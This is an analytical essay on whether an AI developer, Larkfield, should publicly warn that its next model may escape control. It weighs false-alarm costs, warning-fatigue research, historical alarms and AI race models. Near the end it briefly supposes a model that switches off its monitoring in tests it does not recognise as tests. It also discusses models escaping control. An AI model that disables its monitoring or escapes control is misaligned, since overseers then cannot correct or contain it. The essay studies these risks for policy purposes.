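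Legislation is now a prospect mainly because of the election. Voters choose a Congress for many reasons, so it is hard to attribute the new majority to Coxon's or Amodei's warnings. The warnings may still matter in 2027, because legislators who want to regulate AI can now quote its developers in support. But that would be too late for a case like Larkfield's, where a model may escape within months.

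If 2026 is a guide, a general warning from Larkfield would lead to a lot of attention, sympathetic statements from its rivals and a voluntary agreement that stops no training runs. Larkfield would have a better chance of a firm response if it could point to something that had already gone wrong outside its laboratory, but so far its model has misbehaved only in tests.

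## What a false alarm costs

Larkfield's team thinks its next model has a 20% chance of escaping. If that estimate is right, a public warning has an 80% chance of being a false alarm. A false alarm could frighten people, leave expensive computers idle and make the next warning easier to ignore. Whether Larkfield should risk one depends on how these harms compare with the good a true warning would do.

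### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm a warning would avert if it is, and C the harm a false alarm would do. A warning is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(B + C). This threshold is 50% if B and C are equal, and falls to 10%, the figure in Larkfield's promise, if B is nine times C.

B counts only the damage that the warning can be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape would do $10 trillion of damage and that a public warning has a 5% chance of causing a halt that prevents it. B is then $500 billion. If a false alarm would cost $50 billion in delayed products and lost investment, the threshold is 50/550, or about 9%. At the team's estimate of 20%, a warning has an expected benefit of $100 billion and an expected cost of $40 billion, so Larkfield should speak.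 The team member who puts the risk at 5% would expect a benefit of $25 billion and a cost of $47.5 billion, and should prefer silence.

The 5% chance that anyone acts is the least certain of these numbers. After Trump's refusal in September 2026, a pessimist might put it at 1%. At 1%, B falls to $100 billion and the threshold rises to 33%, so Larkfield should stay quiet or find a better way to get the training runs stopped.

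The calculation changes again if a false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a real danger of a similar kind will arise later, and that a false alarm now would make a warning about it 40% less effective. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × $500 billion, or $60 billion, which should be added to C.

| Invented assumptions | B | C, including lost trust | Threshold |
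|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that a warning brings a halt; no trust lost | $500 billion | $50 billion | 9% |
| 1% chance; no trust lost | $100 billion | $50 billion | 33% |
| 5% chance; later warning 40% less effective | $500 billion | $110 billion | 18% |
| 1% chance; later warning 40% less effective | $100 billion | $62 billion | 38% |

If false alarms did not reduce trust, the threshold for issuing a warning would fall towards zero as the catastrophe got larger. Someone who thinks human extinction is immeasurably bad would then want a warning at the slightest hint of it, and developers might never stop issuing warnings. But a false alarm weakens later warnings by reducing trust, and the larger the catastrophe, the more harm this does. With the numbers above, the threshold never falls below about 11%, however large the catastrophe.

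These calculations assume that Larkfield would lose no trust by staying silent. If people later learned that it had known of a real danger and kept quiet, they would probably believe it less, which is a reason to set the threshold lower. Larkfield would also bear only part of the harm from a false alarm, because the public might start to doubt other developers' warnings too.

Weather researchers have studied how false alarms affect people's response to later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modified the standard cost calculation so that fewer people comply as false alarms become more common. The less people tolerate false alarms, the higher the best probability threshold for issuing a warning. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a society whose trust rises after each correct warning and falls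 after each false alarm or missed flood. Even when false alarms had no direct cost, forecasters did best with a fairly high threshold, because false alarms left people less prepared for later floods. The choice of threshold mattered more where floods were rare, since forecasters had few chances to regain trust. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their simple model of trust.

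When a missed event kills people, though, even many false alarms can be worth accepting. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting model on past records from Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*. They estimated that acting on its forecasts could have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. But they assumed that people would act on the alert that mattered, and hikers might have ignored it after finding the trails closed 40 times already.

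### Do people stop listening?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes tornadoes a good subject for research on the effects of false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties across parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after accounting for other factors such as tornado strength.

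Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 south-eastern states and matched the answers to five years of local warning records. Respondents guessed that around 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the true average was close to 88%. The actual local rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and the odds rose by about 1% for each percentage point. In an earlier survey of 640 students, the odds of sheltering fell by almost the same amount per point.

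Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they did, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. People who take warnings seriously may both shelter more and remember more false alarms, and a small group that ignores warnings could greatly increase deaths without much changing a survey average. Deaths are therefore probably the better measure, although areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully account for. Lim and colleagues also describe a survey of 804 people in which those in areas with more false alarms took less protective action, even though they did not know how common false alarms were.

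An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other local differences. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked 354 students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 nights. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's doctoral thesis (2014), gives the details. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the formula gives a threshold of 20%. A comparison group saw only a temperature forecast, while most students had advice from a computer aid. The researchers varied how cautious the aid was, and between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

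Students trusted the aid somewhat less when it gave more false alarms, but they did not consistently follow its advice less often. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to how well they decided or how often they followed the advice. Stating the probability of freezing alongside the advice improved their decisions and led them to follow the advice more often.

Larkfield should therefore probably publish its 20% estimate, but LeClerc also found a drawback to giving probabilities. In an earlier version of the task, it was best to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. A 20% chance of losing control of a model could likewise sound reassuring. LeClerc suggested also telling people how much more likely an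 event is than usual, but nobody knows how often AI models usually escape human control.

Newer studies have used real emergencies. In October 2024 a planned military explosion set off Israel's earthquake warning system, which alerted more than a million people. It was the country's first public earthquake alert. For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Most were still willing to follow earthquake alerts, although they tolerated false ones less than false missile alerts. Trust largely survived a false first alarm, which is encouraging for Larkfield.

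People can also tire of warnings for reasons other than false alarms. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around the time of more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People at first moved quickly to safety, but their response weakened over the following months. Neither false alarms nor people finding closer shelter explained the decline. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of the later civilian casualties would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

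### How far an AI alarm resembles a weather warning

A false alarm from Larkfield would probably lose more trust than a false tornado warning does. People who live with tornadoes know that some warnings are real, and they can usually respond by going indoors for a while. Nobody has seen an AI model cause a catastrophe, and Larkfield wants three companies to respond to its warning by stopping work worth billions. The warning would also come from a company with commercial interests rather than a public weather service.

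A closer comparison is Carnation, a town in Washington State where false sirens have repeatedly warned that a dam upstream had failed. The dam has never failed. One resident told Nautilus that she would panic if the siren sounded now, but would wait to find out whether it was real. Waiting could be fatal in a flood. After a warning from Larkfield, waiting would do less harm if the danger was still months away and people used the time to send in inspectors.

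The audience that matters most to Larkfield is the few hundred officials and legislators who could order the halt. The studies of tornadoes and air raids provide little evidence about how such people react. Officials might understand better than the public that a 20% risk usually comes to nothing. But they have careers to protect, and a minister who halted an industry for no visible reason might be very reluctant to do it again.

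The evidence suggests that Larkfield would lose some trust after one honest, well-explained false alarm, but probably not most of it. Repeated alarms are more worrying. If five developers each honestly warned of a 20% chance of a different, unrelated danger, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five occurred. Individual employees could add more false alarms, since a false alarm becomes more likely as more people are able to raise one (the unilateralist's curse).

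### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a new kind of influenza broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, a dozen others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that around 200 more had caught it. The virus seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. In the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, most of the vaccine had arrived too late to help much, so officials had reason to hurry.

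In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the decision for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2% to 20%. These doubts disappeared as the advice moved up the government. The health secretary wrote to the White House budget office that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

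The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that can cause paralysis. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which suggests more than 400 extra cases in all, and roughly 30 people died.

Given what was known in March, the programme may still have been a reasonable gamble. If it would have saved 100,000 lives in a pandemic, even a 2% chance of one meant an expected 2,000 lives saved. But the government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it, as one of its advisers suggested early on. Officials replied that influenza could spread faster than they could vaccinate people. This was a serious objection, but it was less convincing by October, after a southern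 hemisphere winter with no sign of the virus.

The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job, and newspapers called the programme a fiasco. The loss of public trust is harder to measure, since many people already disliked vaccines or distrusted the government. Most of the harm came from the vaccinations rather than the warning. In Larkfield's case, the equivalent harm would come from a drastic government response that is hard to reverse, such as seizing its computers. A pause that expires after a few months would do much less harm if the warning proved wrong.

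### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company published a small version but withheld the full one, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment. OpenAI did not predict a catastrophe, so this was not a public alarm, but headlines described a machine too dangerous to release.

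OpenAI had some evidence for its concern. The model's text was noticeably more convincing than that of earlier systems, and nobody knew how quickly people would misuse it. Others could also build something similar. That August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released progressively larger versions and then, in November, the full model, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

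OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months, which did little harm. Outside researchers used some of that time to study how people might misuse the model. But several AI scientists accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and critics still cite GPT-2 when a developer says a model is too dangerous to release. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduced trust. It may matter today because Dario Amodei, who helped write the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, are among the people now giving warnings.

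OpenAI's warning was wrong mainly about timing. People now use much more capable models to produce spam and propaganda, much as OpenAI feared. But OpenAI had warned about one particular model, and when that model proved fairly harmless, the whole concern looked foolish. If Larkfield named its next model in a warning and that model turned out to be safe, its concern could look foolish too, even if the model after that was unsafe.

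In 2023, as prominent scientists and executives warned the public that AI might cause human extinction, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, feared that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI that could cause extinction was probably more than ten years away. He suggested that by 2028 the public might have seen many benefits from AI and no catastrophe, so the 2023 warnings would look silly just as the real danger was approaching. He wanted people to keep raising the issue while saying clearly that nobody knew when the danger would come.

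One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the warnings had been baseless. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was plausible and a strong objection. By late 2026 that reader seems to have been mostly right, since AI has advanced quickly and the warnings have grown more prominent. But another reader expected useful, apparently harmless AI to make people less willing to believe in the risk, and Trump's dismissal of "negative forces" fits that prediction quite well.

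### An alarm that prevents its own proof

People learned that GPT-2 was fairly harmless because OpenAI eventually released it. Suppose instead that Larkfield warns the public, the government halts all three training runs and no model escapes. Larkfield will say the halt worked, while its critics will say there was never any danger. People won't be able to tell from the outcome who is right, because it would look the same either way.

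If the government ignored the warning and the rivals finished their models safely, that would not show whether the warning was justified, since Larkfield had given that outcome a good chance all along. Only a catastrophe would make the warning look clearly right. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers mistakenly call him an alarmist when they find none. But a single estimate of 5% or 20% is almost impossible to prove wrong, so people cannot easily hold Larkfield to account for a careless one either.

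False alarms in other fields are often easier to identify. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly told people to shelter from an incoming missile and withdrew the alert 38 minutes later (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*). When an American earthquake alert system sent a false alert in December 2025, lawmakers demanded an explanation within days (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Investigators can find and correct errors like these, but Larkfield's critics and supporters might still be arguing years later about whether its warning was a false alarm.

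Disease control faces the same difficulty as Larkfield. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning Systems*, a review of warnings for diseases spread by insects and similar carriers, notes that when prevention works, people see no outbreak and may begin to doubt the warnings. In 2026 the New Zealand city of Wellington ordered evacuations before a storm that did less damage than forecasters had feared, and some people called this an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, propose that authorities explain such decisions clearly at the time and publish a review afterwards. They argue that warnings generally keep working despite false alarms if people understand the basis for the warnings.

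A review could check the reasoning behind Larkfield's warning, though not whether its next model would have escaped. Larkfield could save the partly trained model and let outside testers study it under strict containment. It could also publish predictions that people can check without a disaster, for example that the saved model will switch off its monitoring in at least a third of the tests it does not recognise as tests. If the model did so in almost none of them, Larkfield should admit that it probably overestimated the danger.

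### Graded alerts

A company could also use several levels of alert, so that it doesn't have to choose between silence and its strongest warning. The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried both a single alarm and a graded scale. Under its rules, a country must assess an unusual health event within 48 hours of learning of it. If the event might threaten other countries, the country must tell the WHO within another 24 hours. The WHO's director-general consults a committee of outside experts before deciding whether to declare an international emergency. Any temporary recommendations issued with the declaration expire after three months unless the WHO renews them.

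The WHO made eight such declarations between 2009 and 2024. The first concerned another swine flu. The WHO also had a separate six-phase scale for flu, which measured how far a virus had spread rather than how dangerous it was. In June 2009 it moved to the highest phase, although most cases were mild. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. The following year, uptake of the winter flu vaccine among French people eligible to get it free fell from about 60% to just over 50%. Other concerns about the vaccine may also have contributed, but this is some of the best evidence that an apparent overreaction can reduce later cooperation.

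The WHO responded too slowly to Ebola in 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said in June that the outbreak in West Africa was out of control, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000. An independent panel criticised the delay and recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that officials could raise concern earlier without declaring a full emergency.

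The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020, when countries outside China had confirmed fewer than 100 cases. This was its highest formal alarm at the time, yet many governments did little for weeks. More of them acted after March 11, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no formal effect under its rules. Hospitals in northern Italy were filling up by then, so the word may have made little difference. Since September 2025, the WHO has had a "pandemic emergency" level above the ordinary emergency.

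This record only modestly supports graded alerts. A scale can mislead people if it measures the wrong thing, and they may ignore every level but the highest. An intermediate level might have helped during the Ebola outbreak, when officials were reluctant to use the only alarm they had.

Larkfield should therefore base its warning levels on how likely an escape is and how soon it could happen, and each level should require a particular action. At the lowest level, it might let outside testers in and announce that it cannot show its next model is safe. At the second, it would pause training and publish its request to the government. It would raise the full public alarm only if its panel put the risk above the threshold and the government had not acted in time.

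Executives who feared embarrassment could still try to stay at the second level for as long as possible, so the same panel should decide when to move up. It should also be able to lower the level publicly if new tests are reassuring. People have more reason to believe Larkfield's warnings if they have seen it lower an alert when the evidence improved.

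## Does an alarm speed up the race?

If Larkfield warns the public that its next model may escape human control, its rivals and foreign governments will hear the warning too. Some of them may conclude that Larkfield has found something worth having. A general who learns that a machine could take over the internet might be frightened, or he might want one for his own country. A warning meant to stop three training runs could then lead another country to start its own.

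A warning could speed up the race even if it is true and everyone believes it, so careful testing would not remove this worry. How serious the worry is depends on what people learn from the warning. Simple mathematical models of technology races help distinguish the different cases.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of disaster, however careful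 the losers were.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do.

Suppose that Larkfield has only one rival, that enmity is 1 and that capabilities range from 0 to 2. If neither company knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. Larkfield would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points if it gave up a tenth of its precautions. But it would also add a 10% chance of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both companies therefore take every precaution.

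If each company knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A company with a capability of 0.6 knows that it will probably lose, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If its rival turns out to be even less capable, it wins and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

If both companies know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Larkfield leads by 0.3 and the enmity is 1. If Larkfield chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing one just under 0.2. The rival would then have almost a 20% chance of success, and it has nothing to lose by trying. Larkfield can remove the rival's incentive to try only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, because the rival would then have to abandon all precautions just to tie. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of 0.1, it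 would be 90%.

The table uses the paper's formulas to give the average chance of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

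In each row, the danger rises as the teams learn more about capabilities, which makes this knowledge an information hazard. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when everyone knows everyone's capability than when each team knows only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the danger is 67% in the first case and 78% in the second.

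According to the table, an alarm that drew a third team into a two-team race and changed nothing else would raise the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%.

These results rest on strong assumptions: the first powerful AI decides everything, precautions always slow a team down, all the teams are equally hostile to each other, they cannot make an agreement, and no government can stop them. The last assumption matters most for Larkfield, because a public alarm is meant to get a government to act. The race model can suggest how competitors would react to a warning, but not whether the warning would end the race.

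### When luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled two states competing for a dangerous military technology, where a better score only makes a state more likely to win. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chances more.

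Luck also changes the effect of information. When states know each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and take desperate risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, the net effect reverses at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

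Nobody can say with much confidence how decisive the AI race is. Revealing who is ahead may do little harm if a lead of a few months usually disappears, but it could be very dangerous if whoever first automates AI research will pull away from everyone else.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe races in which information, true or false, changed what states did. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme little priority, launched one about four months later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would feel too far behind to compete, but they sped up their own missile production. By 1961, when they learned the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, they had 40, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. A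 developer that exaggerated its model's abilities to get a warning taken seriously could provoke a similar reaction.

### News about the danger

In these race models, information means news about who is ahead in capabilities and by how much. An alarm like Larkfield's mainly warns that the technology may ruin whoever wins the race. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse such warnings, but their two-team example can show what effect one might have.

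Enmity equals G/(G + D), where G is how much better winning would be for a team than losing, and D is how much worse a disaster would be than losing. News of danger raises D, so it lowers enmity. But alarms might also raise G, by convincing people that winning is worth more than they thought.

Suppose that G and D both start at 1, so enmity is 0.5, and that both companies know Larkfield leads by 0.3. The table shows how different kinds of news would change the leader's choice.

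| What both companies learn | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.6 | 40% |
| Larkfield's lead is only 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The gain from winning is twice as large | 0.45 | 55% |
| A disaster would cost twice as much | 0.9 | 10% |
| The gain and the cost are both twice as large | 0.6 | 40% |

An alarm that impresses people as much as it frightens them therefore doesn't change the danger. If it frightens them more than it impresses them, they race less. Such an alarm can reduce the danger even if it attracts a new competitor. In the earlier table, going from two teams at an enmity of 1 to three teams at an enmity of 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 32%.

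This calculation depends on everyone believing that the danger applies to them. A rival that considers itself more careful than Larkfield may accept that the prize is enormous but assume that only Larkfield would lose control of it. A foreign government could easily think the same about American companies.

Several newer analyses deal with the fear of disaster more directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas compare the harm the states expect from a catastrophe with the gain from winning safely instead of losing safely. If they put the harm below about 1.6 times the gain, each does better by racing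 whatever the other does. If they put it above about 8.9 times the gain, each does better by pausing. In between, each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too.

A convincing alarm might move both states from the first situation to the middle one, where an agreement could hold but they would still have to trust each other. A public alarm has an advantage over a private briefing because each government knows that the other has heard it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) concluded that states will still have reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. It also found that cooperation is more stable when the perceived downsides outweigh the advantage of being first, although competitors may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial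 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also found that adding existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

It may be hard to separate the power of superintelligence from its danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. If that is right, officials who expect a greater advantage should also expect greater danger. But that conclusion takes several steps of reasoning, and a busy official may see only the advantage.

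An experiment gives some reason to be unsure how people would respond to news of danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback at the end if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

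Players in the 90% group made unsafe choices about as often as players in the 60% group. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis of rivalry in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an escaped AI could harm everyone. Even so, telling people that something is riskier may not slow them much when they see a rival moving ahead.

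### Einstein's letter

Axios reported that Alex Zhao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Physicists gave warnings before that programme began and shortly before it succeeded, and officials responded very differently to the two sets of warnings.

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told President Franklin Roosevelt that physicists would probably soon be able to set up a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. He wrote that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that a single one, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint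 someone to keep government departments informed, look for supplies of uranium and "speed up the experimental work".

Einstein had prepared the letter with the physicist Leo Szilard and the economist Alexander Sachs. The outbreak of war delayed it, and Sachs delivered it on October 11. According to the US National Archives' note on the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, the letter launched what became the Manhattan Project.

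The letter resembles a developer's alarm in that Einstein was an expert describing a terrible new technology that officials had barely considered. He also wrote that he felt a duty to tell President Roosevelt about it. But he wrote in private, and he asked for the work to go faster. He feared that Germany would build the bomb first, not that an American bomb would harm Americans. In the terms of the race models, he told Roosevelt that the prize was large and a rival was after it, which are both reasons to race.

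Einstein's letter is therefore poor evidence that news of a danger starts races. It does show what can happen if a leader remembers only half of a warning like Larkfield's, and how much harm a mistake about a rival can do. Newsweek later quoted Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

Another warning from inside the programme was more like Larkfield's. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged the government to delay until scientists had done more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, and the work continued. News of the danger did not speed up the programme, but the scientists could largely answer Teller with calculations, and nobody yet has a similar calculation to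 show whether Larkfield's model will escape.

### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly ready. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy trust and make an agreement to control nuclear weapons much harder to reach. Without an effective agreement, they wrote, the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" that such weapons existed.

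The Franck Report's advice depended on whether an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. If it was, the report recommended that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, and offer to give it up if other countries would too. If it was not, the report said even a demonstration might be a mistake, because without a demonstration other countries would join the race only reluctantly, unsure whether a bomb could work at all.

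The scientists therefore took seriously the idea that revealing a dangerous technology encourages others to build it. But they did not expect secrecy to work for more than a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

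Their report did not change the government's policy. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, a panel of senior scientists concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. On June 21, ten days after the report's date, the committee advising on the bomb recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning.

Franck and his colleagues resemble Larkfield's safety team more closely than Einstein does. They knew the technology from the inside, warned about a danger to every country, and asked for restraint. But their warning was confidential, the kind the third camp prefers, and existed in only six copies. The public could not read it until 1946, after the bombings. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that even then, military censors had removed several purely political passages, including one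 arguing that the way the world first learned of nuclear weapons could be of fateful importance.

Nobody can know what would have happened if the scientists had gone public. They would have broken the law in wartime and revealed the bomb's existence, and the arms race might have started a few weeks earlier. They might also have started a public debate about how to use the bomb. But the warning would have come late, because officials had already spent years and a noticeable share of national income on the bomb, and the first test was about five weeks away. A warning is probably easier to act on before a government or company has invested so much.

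The two episodes suggest that officials listen more readily to people who warn them to build a weapon than to people who warn them to hold back. Two cases from the same war are too few to establish a rule, but the American government behaved similarly in 2026, when it responded faster to models good at hacking than to the risk of losing control of AI.

An alarm about AI would also reveal less than one about the bomb would have. In 1945 even the fact that the bomb worked was secret. Larkfield's rivals are already training models of about the same size, so they would learn little from its announcement except that Larkfield was in trouble.

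### Evidence about AI

Direct evidence that officials, investors or Chinese institutions have treated developers' warnings as a reason to speed up or to cooperate is thin.

Some people have used the danger as an argument for racing. In a June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would allow it to spend time on safety at the critical moment. On this reasoning, a frightening warning is a reason to get further ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a government might not use its lead that way, and that China might attack before the United States could finish.

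However, the wish to win the race mostly came before the warnings. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Trump's administration also already wanted to win the race when the warnings of 2026 came, so it almost certainly did not get the idea from them.

Signs of cooperation are just as hard to interpret. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments acted soon after scientists and executives warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. The United States issued an order requiring developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. Britain and the United States then set up institutes to study AI safety. Roussel and colleagues think the warnings triggered these steps. That is plausible,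 but the sudden popularity of ChatGPT would have drawn governments' attention anyway. The steps also fell far short of a pause, and American policy later turned back towards competition. The US–China hotline of 2026 may have resulted more from the Hugging Face incident than from any warning.

It is unclear whether China is even racing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the story of a superintelligence race. However, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This makes it harder to be sure that China is not racing, although a company's ambitions are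 not the same as a national programme.

If China is not racing, an alarm could do more harm than it would in a race already at full speed, because Chinese leaders might decide that they could no longer wait. Rendall and colleagues suggest another danger. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the risk of losing control, but they are also less likely to attack a rival to stop it from building one. If Larkfield convinced them that a model might soon escape or improve itself very quickly, a few might consider sabotaging the data centre. That seems unlikely between countries with nuclear weapons, but an alarm is meant to make governments take the technology seriously, and Larkfield cannot control how they respond.

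The effect on companies that are already racing is probably smaller. Help from AI explained much of the speed of Anthropic's progress in 2026, so that speed is not good evidence that the year's warnings made anyone go faster. Larkfield's two rivals already believe that the prize is worth billions, so an alarm can do little to raise that estimate, but it has more room to change what they think about the danger.

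### How Larkfield could word its warning

Larkfield can influence which message people take from its announcement. In the earlier example, it told the public that two other companies might be approaching the same point. This news about capabilities could make each company more anxious to finish first. But the public needs to know that stopping Larkfield alone will not be enough, so Larkfield could say that the problem probably affects any company using similar methods, and tell only the government how close it thinks its rivals are.

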